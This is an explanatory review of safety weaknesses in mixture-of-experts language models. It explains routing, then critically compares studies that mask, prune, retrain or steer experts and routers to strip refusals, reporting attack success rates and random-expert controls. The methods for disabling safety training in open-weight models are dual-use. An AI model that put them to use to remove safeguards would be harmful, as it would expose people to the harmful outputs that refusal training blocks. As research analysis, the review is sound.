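# Security and safety weaknesses of mixture-of-experts language models: routing attacks, backdoored experts and uneven safety training

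## How does a mixture-of-experts model work, and where could its safety training sit?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for every token and picks the top few. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token.

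*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the design to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a set of local networks and a gate that blended their outputs. Every local network usually ran on every input, so a bigger mixture needed proportionally more computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues avoided this by running only the few networks with the highest scores. The GShard system then put such layers inside a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with more than 600 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that a network learns). *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) brought the design to a widely used open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run.

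Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a dense model, the weights that learned to refuse are used for every token. In an MoE model, each token is processed only by the experts that the router picks, so the model might fail to refuse if the router leaves out the experts that learned to do so. This may not be a problem, for instance if refusal depends on parts of the network that process every token.

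### One token through one layer

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Mixtral) that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces that single block with a set of experts, each a separate feed-forward network, and leaves attention unchanged.

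Suppose the running representation x of one token arrives at the router. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which yields one score s for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores; call that set K. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the surviving scores into weights g that add up to 1. Each expert in K processes x, the layer multiplies each output by its weight, and the weighted sum joins the running representation:

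y = x + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), both sums running over the experts in K

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and y is the layer's output. Li writes the layer this way, and Jiang and colleagues define the weights on Mixtral's experts by the same softmax over the top scores. The router is a tiny part of the model. Mixtral's has 4,096 × 8 parameters in each of 32 layers, or about a million of the model's 47 billion.

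If four experts, A to D, have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2, the router picks A and B. The exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so A gets a weight of 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 and B gets 0.27. C and D do not run.

If A is masked, meaning that the router cannot select it while the model runs, the router still selects two experts, now B and C. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Masking an expert therefore also brings in a replacement, and B, which was already selected, now has more than twice its previous weight.

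Masking an expert also brings in a replacement and changes the remaining experts' weights, which makes masking experiments harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction in the running representation pushes the model towards refusing, and that A, B and C contribute 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4 along it. With A present, the layer adds 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.78. With A masked, it adds 0.62 × 0.2 − 0.38 × 0.4 = −0.03. Deleting A's output without changing the rest of the layer would have given 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.05. The further fall from 0.05 to −0.03 is the combined effect of adding C and increasing B's weight, and comparing refusal rates before and after masking does not separate this effect from the loss of A. Masking the same number of randomly chosen experts is a partial control, since that also brings in replacements.

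Some models compute the weights differently. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to the scores of all the experts before choosing and does not rescale afterwards. In the example, A and B would then get 0.61 and 0.22, and the remaining 0.17 would go unused. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a third method, which applies a sigmoid function to each score separately and then rescales over the chosen experts, giving 0.55 and 0.45. All of these methods select A and B, but they differ in how much of the layer's output depends on A. This is one reason to be cautious about applying a masking result from one model to another.

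### Expert counts, shared experts and load balancing

Each MoE layer has its own router and experts, so a model's total number of experts is the number per layer times the number of MoE layers. Three open-weight models appear repeatedly in research on this subject. The figures below come from their developers' papers, except for OLMoE's layer count, which is from *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), and Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameter counts, which are from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Qwen3-30B-A3B's layer and expert counts are from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Active parameters are those the model uses to process a single token.

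| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Used per token in each layer | Experts in all | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |

Each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts, about 6 per cent, compared with a quarter of the experts in Mixtral. *SAFEX* (2025) works with the same total of 6,144 to study whether some experts matter more than others for refusal, which the next section covers.

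Developers have moved towards many small experts because these allow more combinations. Muennighoff and colleagues count 28 possible pairs in a Mixtral layer and more than 4.4 billion possible sets of eight in an OLMoE layer. In their trials, with compute held constant, moving from 8 experts with 1 active to 32 with 4 active improved two benchmarks by around 10 per cent, and moving to 64 with 8 active added another 1 to 2 per cent. No set of refusal examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of those combinations, but there are few enough experts that training could in principle reach each one.

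The experts in a mixture-of-experts model can be less specialized than their name suggests. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious specialization by topic in Mixtral: the router distributed biology abstracts, philosophy papers and LaTeX manuscripts among the experts in much the same way. Its choices seemed more related to syntax, with indentation in code going to the same experts each time. In OLMoE's seventh layer, by contrast, one expert handles mostly religious vocabulary, another place names, and another words for family members. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense network and stayed similar, but Mixtral's developers have published little about its training, so this remains a guess. Given this difference between the models, a finding about "safety experts" in one may not have a counterpart in the other.

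Some designs add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. DeepSeek-V3 adds their outputs to the sum without scaling them by a router weight. Shared experts are meant to store knowledge that all tokens need once, so that the routed experts (those the router selects among) can specialise. Evidence for a benefit is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a layer using 3 of 31 routed experts plus a shared expert did slightly worse than one using 4 of 32 routed experts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that shared experts slowed inference without measurably improving quality. Qwen3 has no shared experts, while the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 2 per layer alongside 64 routed experts, of which it uses 6. None of the three models in the table has a shared expert, so an experiment on those models alone cannot show whether refusal behaviour would become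 concentrated in shared experts.

Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to keep selecting the same few experts, and the others get too little training. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) calls this routing collapse. Muennighoff and colleagues reproduced its early stages by training a model without any countermeasure. In the model's first layer, every token initially went to a single expert. A second expert eventually received some of the tokens, while the others used memory but contributed little.

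The usual way to spread tokens more evenly across experts is to add a penalty called a load-balancing loss during training. For N experts it equals N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the routing probability assigned to that expert across the batch. The penalty rises when both concentrate on the same few experts. Muennighoff and colleagues add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.01. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. It gives each expert a bias that affects whether the expert is selected but not how much weight its output receives. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

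*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared balancing expert use within small slices of a batch with balancing it over the whole batch, and found that experts specialise more under the looser, whole-batch rule, which Qwen3 adopts. Under that rule, an expert can process its full share of tokens in training but almost none from a particular kind of text. An expert's activation frequency (the share of tokens for which the router selects it) therefore means little unless the texts it was measured on are specified, because an expert rarely used on those texts may be used often on others.

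### Why developers choose the design

MoE models appeal to developers because the compute needed to process a token depends on the number of active parameters, so adding experts increases a model's capacity while keeping the compute per token roughly constant. In a controlled experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues compared a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters to an MoE model with the same number active and 6.9 billion in total. The MoE model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the training tokens. Because it processed only 23,600 tokens per second on each processor, against 37,500 for the dense model, it reached that performance about twice as fast in actual training time. The Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters.

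The drawback is that the server has to keep every expert in memory, since the router might send a token to any of them. Jiang and colleagues note that Mixtral's memory use depends on its 47 billion total parameters, not the 13 billion active ones.

Developers of large open-weight models have mostly adopted the MoE design. DeepSeek (2026) describes DeepSeek V4, released in April, as an MoE series that keeps the expert design of DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists an August revision of the larger V4 model with 1.65 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion, or about 3 per cent. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 119 billion parameters in total and 128 experts, with 4 active per token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters with 41 billion active, though the company is withdrawing that model at the end of October 2026 in favour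 of a successor. Li also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 128 experts and 4 active per token, and Kimi K2, with 384 experts and 8 active. Most published safety experiments use much smaller models.

### How models learn to refuse, and where the lesson could end up

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of replies to the same request and raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse. Jiang et al. and Muennighoff et al. both follow this order. DeepSeek-V3's second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training uses a reward signal to make the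 good ones more probable.

OLMoE's scores on XSTest give a rough idea of what each training stage contributes. The test mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, and a model scores well by refusing only the unsafe ones. OLMoE scored 59.7 after pretraining, 84.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6 after preference optimisation, so the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Its developers list no dataset for these stages whose stated domain is safety. The model's refusals presumably came from general-purpose instruction data, and they may be shallower than those of a model deliberately trained to refuse unsafe requests.

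Neither stage specifies which part of the network should change. The training signal depends on the text of the reply and reaches every trainable weight that helped produce it. As Li points out, an expert that the router does not select for a token receives no gradient (no corrective signal) from that token. By the time refusal training starts, the router's pattern of selection is largely set. In OLMoE, up to 60 per cent of expert choices already matched the final ones after 1 per cent of pretraining, and the overall pattern of expert use stayed about the same through fine-tuning. Refusal training in such a model mainly changes the experts that the router already tended to select for that sort of text.

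Refusal could sit in four obvious places, one of which is the router. In that case, training would have shifted the router's scores so that a harmful request goes to experts whose outputs lead to a refusal, and sending the same tokens to other experts would undo the refusal. Router decisions are easy to record, as *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) observes, and this may be why so many studies begin with them. Newer designs can limit this possibility to certain layers. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an independent page of technical notes, the first three MoE layers of that model assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule, so safety training has no learned routing to alter there.

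If safety training produces refusals by changing the weights of the routed experts, the router might still send a harmful request to the same experts as before training. The routing record would then look normal, but masking or retraining those experts would weaken the refusals.

Safety training could also sit in the shared experts or in attention. Both run for every token, so even an attacker with full control of the routing could not bypass them. Because attention comes before the router in each layer, it may already have added some signal of harm to the running representation, and an expert that activates more often on harmful prompts may only be responding to that signal. Frequent activation on harmful text is therefore weak evidence that an expert recognises harm, let alone that it produces the refusal. Refusal could also draw on all four places, in proportions that differ from model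 to model.

### What an attacker can do, and how studies keep score

A security result means little unless readers know what access to the model it assumes. White-box access is the ability to read or change a model's weights and internal states. The developer has it, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Every masking experiment requires it. Prompt-only access, which ordinary customers of a hosted service have, is the ability only to send text to a model and read its replies.

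A supplier publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) or a single expert for others to build into their own model. The supplier can alter the weights before release but can't control what the recipient does afterwards, though they may be able to get some text into the finished system's input. These conditions suit a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

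The remaining attacker is another user of the same server, who sends text to try to affect someone else's replies. The formula above uses only the token's own representation, so other customers' tokens do not change its result. However, servers process many customers' tokens in one batch, and an implementation that caps how many tokens an expert may take from a batch can let one customer's tokens affect how another's are processed. This problem belongs with attacks on the router.

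Two figures summarise most experiments. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered rather than refused. The judge may be a list of stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with a scoring guide, or a person. Phrase lists take little compute, but they count any text without a listed phrase as an answer, including refusals in unusual wording.

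The refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100 per cent. For example, a model given 100 harmful requests might refuse 40, repeat one word endlessly in reply to 10, wander off the subject in 20, and give real help in 30. Its refusal rate would be 40 per cent. Its ASR would be 60 per cent if the judge counts every reply that is not a refusal, 50 per cent if the judge leaves out the gibberish, and 30 per cent if the judge counts only useful answers.

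*RASET*, a red-teaming study by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports ASR at three levels for this reason. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite first labels each reply as harmful or not. Rules then discard empty, repetitive or garbled text. Finally, a language model grades each reply's relevance and specificity from 1 to 5, and the strictest ASR counts only replies graded 4 or higher.

Such care matters more for MoE models than for dense ones. Masking an expert or forcing a different route sends tokens to experts that were not trained to handle them, which can make the text incoherent. A broken model refuses less often because it no longer produces coherent sentences. A drop in the refusal rate is therefore much more convincing alongside evidence that the model still performs normally on ordinary tasks. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a claim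 of improved safety also needs a refusal rate on harmless requests.

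## Do a few experts carry the model's refusals?

If safety training mainly changed a handful of routed experts, masking those experts should remove most of a model's refusals. In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues tried this on four open-weight models. Masking a few experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points in each model, a large drop for so small a change, but roughly three quarters of the refusals remained. Other groups have since repeated or varied the experiment, and later work suggests that refusals depend on a wider set of experts and on parts of the network that process every token.

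### Sorting experts by when they are active

Lai and colleagues began by running each model on three groups of prompts. The first contains harmful requests from existing test sets, spread evenly over several categories such as fraud. The second contains jailbreaks, which are the same requests rewritten to get past the model's refusal training. The third contains harmless requests. They recorded which experts the router selected at every token to calculate each expert's activation frequency on each group.

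Lai and colleagues adapted a statistical method called stability selection to make these frequencies depend less on which prompts were sampled. They drew several samples of prompts from the same group, listed the most active experts in each, and kept only the experts that appeared on every list. This excludes experts that rank highly only because of a few unusual prompts.

Lai and colleagues then compared the stable lists. They call an expert on both the harmful list and the jailbreak list a "detection" expert, reasoning that it responds to harmful content however the request is worded. They call an expert on the harmful list but not the jailbreak list a "control" expert. Models refuse plain harmful requests more often than jailbreak versions, so the researchers infer that control experts help produce the refusals.

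Neither definition uses the harmless list, which is a serious weakness. An expert that activates often on all English text would appear on both the harmful and jailbreak lists, and would count as a detection expert. Lai and colleagues observed that activation patterns on harmless requests resemble those on plain harmful ones, so some of their detection experts could well be experts like this.

The counts also include tokens from the model's replies. Refusals tend to share their wording, so an expert may be activated often in the harmful group because it handles apologetic phrases once the model has started to refuse. In *Large Language Lobotomy* (2026), Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek warn of a similar bias. If all the harmful examples open with the same words, the experts that process those words will look like refusal experts.

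### Can the "detection" experts tell harmful prompts from harmless ones?

To check the detection experts, Lai and colleagues trained a linear probe on each one, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. Each probe predicted whether a prompt was harmful from the expert's average output over the prompt's tokens. For comparison, they trained probes in the same way on five experts chosen at random from nearby positions. The probes on detection experts did consistently better on held-out prompts, across models and measures of accuracy.

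The probe result shows that information about harm is easier to read from the detection experts' outputs than from those of their neighbours. It does not show whether the model uses that information when it refuses, and the information may have come from attention rather than from the experts themselves. The random experts used as a baseline matched the detection experts in position but not in activation frequency, so part of the gap may come from how much training each expert had on this sort of text.

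### Masking the "control" experts

Lai and colleagues tested the control experts by masking them and measuring how often the model still refused plain harmful requests.

| Model | Control experts masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in points | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 | 74% |
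| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 | 72% |

The share in the last column is the refusal rate after masking divided by the rate before. *SAFEX* concludes that safety relies "disproportionately" on a few specialised experts. That's fair in the sense that masking twelve of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts (0.2 per cent) removed almost a quarter of its refusals. But the model still refused more than seven in ten harmful requests, so these experts can't be the only cause of its refusals.

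The 0.2 per cent figure also makes the intervention look smaller than it was. The control experts come from a list of the busiest ones, which process far more tokens than the average expert. Each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 experts, so 12 experts could account for up to 3 per cent of that token's selections. The same calculation gives up to 3 per cent for Mixtral and deepseek-moe-16b-chat and up to 5 per cent for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. The effect on refusals is still out of proportion to these shares, but much less so than to 0.2 per cent.

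Lai and colleagues also measured refusals on jailbreak versions of the requests, with no experts masked. The jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate by 48.4 points, to 45.2 per cent. If jailbreaks worked mainly by keeping tokens away from the control experts, masking those experts should lower refusals by about as much. Masking caused a drop 45 per cent as large as the jailbreaks did in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 63 per cent as large in both Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat and deepseek-moe-16b-chat, and 82 per cent as large in Mixtral. Losing the control experts may therefore explain much of the jailbreaks' effect on Mixtral, but it leaves more than half of their effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B unexplained.

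### Would masking random experts have done the same?

The natural control is to mask the same number of random experts, but the June 2025 version of *SAFEX* does not report this comparison. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and the *SAFEX* slides mention random experts only as the baseline for the probes.

The nearest thing to a control test is a trial on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which Lai and colleagues left out the stability step. Masking the 15 control experts they selected this way lowered the refusal rate from 93.6 to 86.6 per cent. This 7-point fall is a third of the fall from masking the 12 chosen with the stability step. The result is some evidence that it matters which experts are missing, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone masked 12 arbitrary experts that were just as busy.

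Two other groups have published results for the same masking method. In *GateBreaker*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report an attack success rate (ASR) for each of eight models. They describe all eight figures as their own reproduction, but the figures for the four models in the table above are probably not independent measurements, because each equals exactly 100 minus the refusal rate that Lai and colleagues had published. In the other four models, masking raised the ASR from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 0.6 to 26.8 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, from 10.9 to 28.4 in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and from 6.1 to 30.0 in Huawei's openPangu-Pro-MoE-72B.

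Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five models, including two of these, and found an ASR of 20.5 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 10.5 per cent for Phi-3.5-MoE. Their results suggest that gpt-oss-20b depends more on a few experts than Phi-3.5-MoE does, while the other group's results suggest that Phi-3.5-MoE depends on them much more. The two groups used different harmful requests and different judges, and they may have masked different experts. I would not use this evidence to rank models by how concentrated their refusals are.

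### Busy experts and little-used ones

Wu and colleagues also looked for dedicated safety experts and found none in the two models they examined closely. These were gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 routed experts per layer and no shared ones, and deepseek-moe-16b-chat, which has 64 routed experts and 2 shared ones per layer. They measured how often each routed expert activated on harmful and harmless prompts, counting only the tokens of the user's question. In the middle layer they examined, the experts that activated often on harmful prompts also activated often on harmless ones. They had expected this, because load balancing spreads tokens across experts and a harmful question may differ from a harmless one by a single word.

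Wu and colleagues then removed routed experts from every layer one at a time. In one run they started with the experts that the router used most on harmful prompts, and in another with those it used least. Removing the most-used experts raised the ASR quickly, while removing the least-used ones changed little and sometimes made the model refuse more often. Their explanation is that when little-used experts are missing, the router picks heavily used ones more often, and these contribute more to refusals.

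The researchers removed at most 14 experts per layer, or 44 per cent of those in a gpt-oss-20b layer, because removing more made the models write nonsense, especially when the most-used experts were removed. This is a far larger share than 12 experts in 6,144, and it suggests that refusals draw on many of the experts that the model uses most.

The same experts are used most on both harmful and harmless prompts, so ranking them by use on harmful prompts is close to ranking them by overall use. Removing the most-used experts would probably weaken most of a model's abilities. The experiment would show that these experts matter for refusal in particular only if refusals disappeared faster than other abilities.

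Wu and colleagues extended the removal of busy experts to all eight models, removing three different amounts. The average ASR rose from 19.3 to 29.0 to 45.9 per cent as they removed more, but some models did not follow this trend. Mixtral's ASR was 56.9 per cent after the smallest removal, 21.7 after the middle one and 33.5 after the largest. If each expert contributed separately to refusals, removing more of them could only raise the ASR. Mixtral's results suggest that the experts that replace the removed ones matter a great deal, or that the larger removals damaged the model too much for it to give a harmful answer.

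*GateBreaker* concludes from these experiments that safety is a distributed function, but an appendix describes it as localised in specific, highly used experts. These conclusions seem to conflict, but both can be true if safety is spread across the highly used experts and little-used ones contribute almost nothing to it.

### Parts of experts, and shared experts

A whole expert may be too large a unit for locating refusals. With white-box access, Wu and colleagues disabled a small share of the neurons inside selected experts, which raised the average attack success rate across the eight models from 7.4 to 64.9 per cent.

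This experiment does have random controls. Disabling the same number of neurons at random across all experts gave an average ASR of 7.8 per cent, about the same as disabling none. Choosing random neurons from within the selected experts gave 11.8 per cent. The effect therefore depends mostly on which neurons inside an expert are disabled. An expert might contain a few neurons that matter for refusal among many that serve other functions, in which case masking the whole expert removes both. In two models, however, disabling random neurons from the selected experts had a larger effect, raising the ASR from 10.9 to 28.4 per cent in Hunyuan-A13B and from 6.1 to 21.1 per cent in openPangu-Pro-MoE-72B.

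Four of the models have shared experts, and Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on routed and shared experts separately. The table gives the ASR in each case.

| Model | Unchanged model | Routed experts only | Shared experts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 22.0% | 48.6% | 14.1% | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 76.9% |
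| openPangu-Pro-MoE-72B | 6.1% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 73.1% |

In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat and openPangu-Pro-MoE-72B, the shared experts mattered more, even though each layer has only a few. In deepseek-moe-16b-chat, the routed experts mattered more, and changing only the shared ones left the ASR below that of the untouched model. Refusals can therefore depend heavily on experts that the router cannot skip, though how heavily varies by model. When Lai and colleagues masked routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, they left the shared experts unchanged, which probably contribute a good deal to that model's refusals.

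Three more papers report that changes to routing or to experts weaken refusals, and all three assume white-box access. SteerMoE, a method by Fayyaz and colleagues, controls which experts the router may select. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on five models, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3.1 to 47.1 per cent on their loosest measure. *Large Language Lobotomy* reports a rise from 7.3 to 70.4 per cent after disabling experts chosen using routing records. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (2026) as showing that changing a few routers can turn refusals into harmful answers.

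These figures are hard to compare because the models, test requests and judges differ. The papers are also not fully independent, since Wu and Picek worked on both *GateBreaker* and *Large Language Lobotomy*. A high ASR shows how far an intervention can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show where the refusals came from.

### Three meanings of "safety-critical"

Researchers also use the term "safety-critical expert" for different things. Lai and colleagues' control experts are those that are consistently active when the model receives plain harmful requests, which it mostly refuses, but not when the requests come in jailbreak form.

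Zhang and colleagues look for experts that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Their score for an expert is

S = A(harmful) − λ · A(harmless)

where A is the average routing weight that the expert receives on a set of prompts, and λ determines how much of the harmless activity to subtract. If λ is less than 1, an expert that is busy on everything can still get a fairly high score.

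Liang and colleagues, who want to find experts to retrain as a defence, compare successful jailbreaks with refused requests. Their score is

Δ = P(active | successful jailbreaks) − P(active | refused originals)

They use only pairs in which the model refuses the original request and answers the rewritten one. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing, so the subject of the request can't explain the difference. But an expert might still become more active just because the jailbreak's wording is unusual.

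An example with invented numbers shows how much these criteria can differ in the experts they pick out. The table gives the share of tokens that the router sends to each of four experts. Suppose an expert counts as busy if it receives at least 25 per cent of tokens, and each of the two scores picks out the expert with the highest value.

| Expert | Harmless requests | Harmful requests, refused | Jailbreak versions, answered | What the criteria make of it |
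|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 30% | 30% | "Detection" expert |
| Q | 28% | 28% | 10% | "Control" expert |
| R | 2% | 20% | 20% | Highest score for harmful against harmless |
| S | 10% | 10% | 28% | Highest score for jailbroken against refused |

Each criterion selects a different expert. P has no particular connection to harm, and Q is as active on harmless requests as on harmful ones. R responds to harmful content but isn't active enough to appear on the stable lists. S is most active when the model's safety training fails.

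The contrast between Q and S matters most. Lai and colleagues would choose Q because jailbreaks make it less active, which would also make Liang and colleagues' score for it negative, at −18 points. The two criteria select for opposite changes, so they would rarely choose the same expert on the same data. An expert like Q might help produce refusals, whereas an expert like S might help produce the harmful answer, or might be one that refusal training didn't affect.

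The studies also count different tokens. Lai and colleagues include the model's reply, while Wu and colleagues count only the user's question. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, count only the router's top choice for each of the prompt's last five tokens. But they note that in gpt-oss-20b, the router selects four experts per token and gives the top one only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" disappeared.

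### Do experts chosen this way carry the refusal signal?

Marbut and colleagues used steering to compare experts chosen by routing with randomly chosen ones. A model's running representations of harmful and harmless prompts differ, on average, along a particular direction. Earlier work on dense models found that removing this direction makes a model refuse less. Marbut and colleagues calculated such directions from the outputs of single experts in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. If refusals come from the experts that the router favours on harmful prompts, steering with those experts' directions should weaken refusals more than steering with other experts' directions.

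This happened only in gpt-oss-20b. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), directions from the routing-selected experts gave an average ASR of 32 per cent, against 12 per cent for random experts. The figures were 25 and 23 per cent in Mixtral, and 27 and 28 per cent in OLMoE. When Marbut and colleagues added a system prompt about safety, directions from random experts in Mixtral did better than those from the selected ones. Each expert was tested on only 25 harmful prompts, so small differences mean little, but there's no sign that the selected experts had an advantage in Mixtral or OLMoE.

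Marbut and colleagues suggest that their routing measure may find experts that respond to harmful content rather than those that shape the reply, which are the ones that matter for steering. That would fit Lai and colleagues' division into detection and control experts. It would also mean that an expert's higher activity on harmful prompts is a poor indicator of whether it causes refusals.

Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of random-expert control, in which they retrained experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Retraining a few experts chosen by their score produced an attack success rate of 61.5 per cent on the strictest measure, compared with 8.2 per cent for the same number of random experts. Retraining the experts whose removal most weakened refusals produced a rate of only 20.5 per cent. So the experts a model needs in order to refuse may differ from those whose retraining most easily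 overrides its refusals.

### What masking can establish about location

Suppose that masking a set of experts cuts refusals by 22 points, while masking random, equally active experts in the same layers changes nothing. This would show that some of the model's refusals depend on that set, but not that its experts detect harm or store the refusal. They might pass on a signal from attention, or keep the running representation in a form that later layers need.

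When refusals survive masking, the result is also ambiguous. The masked experts might play no part in refusing, or they might normally play a large part that their replacements can take over. The three quarters of refusals that survived in the SAFEX experiment could come from other routed experts, the replacements, attention or, in the two models that have them, shared experts.

Researchers could test some of these possibilities by deleting an expert's output without letting the router choose a replacement, which would separate the effect of losing the expert from the effect of rerouting. They could also copy the expert's original output back into the masked model and check for refusals. If the refusals returned, that would be much stronger evidence that they depend on the expert's output.

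Steering is a better test than masking experts for refusal signals that never pass through the experts. Marbut and colleagues compared directions taken from a whole layer's output, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers, with directions taken from the experts alone. Whole-layer steering gave an ASR of between 66 and 94 per cent, depending on the model and system prompt. At the same layer and token position, a direction from a single expert achieved 54 per cent of that effect on average, and directions from all the layer's experts together achieved 61 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to refusal signals that bypass the experts. When they could take the direction from another layer, the single-expert figure rose to 78 per cent, so individual experts contain much of the signal, though it is present in more than one place.

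The experts' share shrank when the system prompt included safety instructions. In Mixtral, a single expert at the same position achieved 49 per cent of the whole-layer effect with no system prompt, 9 per cent with a short instruction to refuse, and 1 per cent with a longer safety prompt. OLMoE showed no such decline, but it refused far fewer harmful requests to begin with. Marbut and colleagues propose that the experts hold the refusal behaviour a model learned in training, while attention carries refusals that result from instructions in the system prompt. Testing this directly would require isolating attention's contribution, which they have not yet done.

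## Does the router decide whether the model refuses?

Masking an expert can show that refusals depend on it, but not why the router picked it. The router may respond to whether a request is harmful, sending harmful requests to experts that produce refusals and harmless ones elsewhere. Or it may respond to subject matter, sending any chemistry question to the experts the model uses for chemistry, where the refusal arises if the question is dangerous. In the first case, developers could protect refusals by protecting the routing, but in the second, someone could remove refusals with almost no change to the routing.

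An expert could make the model refuse harmful requests even if the router doesn't distinguish them from harmless ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a layer represents each request by two numbers, one for subject and one for harm. A harmless chemistry question is (2, 0) and a dangerous one is (2, 1). The router's score for expert A is the first number, and its score for expert B is minus the first number. Both questions get scores of 2 and −2, so both go to A. But A processes both numbers, and it can push the model towards refusing in proportion to the second. The model then refuses only the dangerous question, although the routing record is the same for both.

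In real routers, a token's representation can change in many ways without affecting its routing scores. Mixtral's router multiplies the 4,096 numbers representing a token by a matrix with 8 columns, so its scores in a given layer depend on at most 8 directions in the representation. A change along any of the remaining 4,088 or more directions doesn't change any score in that layer, though it may alter the routing in later layers after the experts process it.

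*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) separates each representation into the part that the router uses and the part that it doesn't. In six models, information about language, token identity and position was mainly in the unused part, although some of it reached the router in the earliest and final layers. These features aren't refusal, but the result shows that models keep important information in the part that the router doesn't use.

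### Measuring how far two routes differ

In *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, a revised version of the RASET paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test the two hypotheses by comparing routing records. They keep the subject fixed and vary either whether the model refuses or whether the request is harmful. They then check whether the routing changes as much as it does when the subject changes.

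They use two measures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the router's probabilities for all the experts in a layer. If p and q are the probabilities for two texts at the same token position, and m is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no expert has a nonzero probability in both. For example, changing two experts' weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38 gives a divergence of about 0.007, and swapping 0.73 and 0.27 gives 0.11. Zhang and colleagues average the divergence over tokens and layers.

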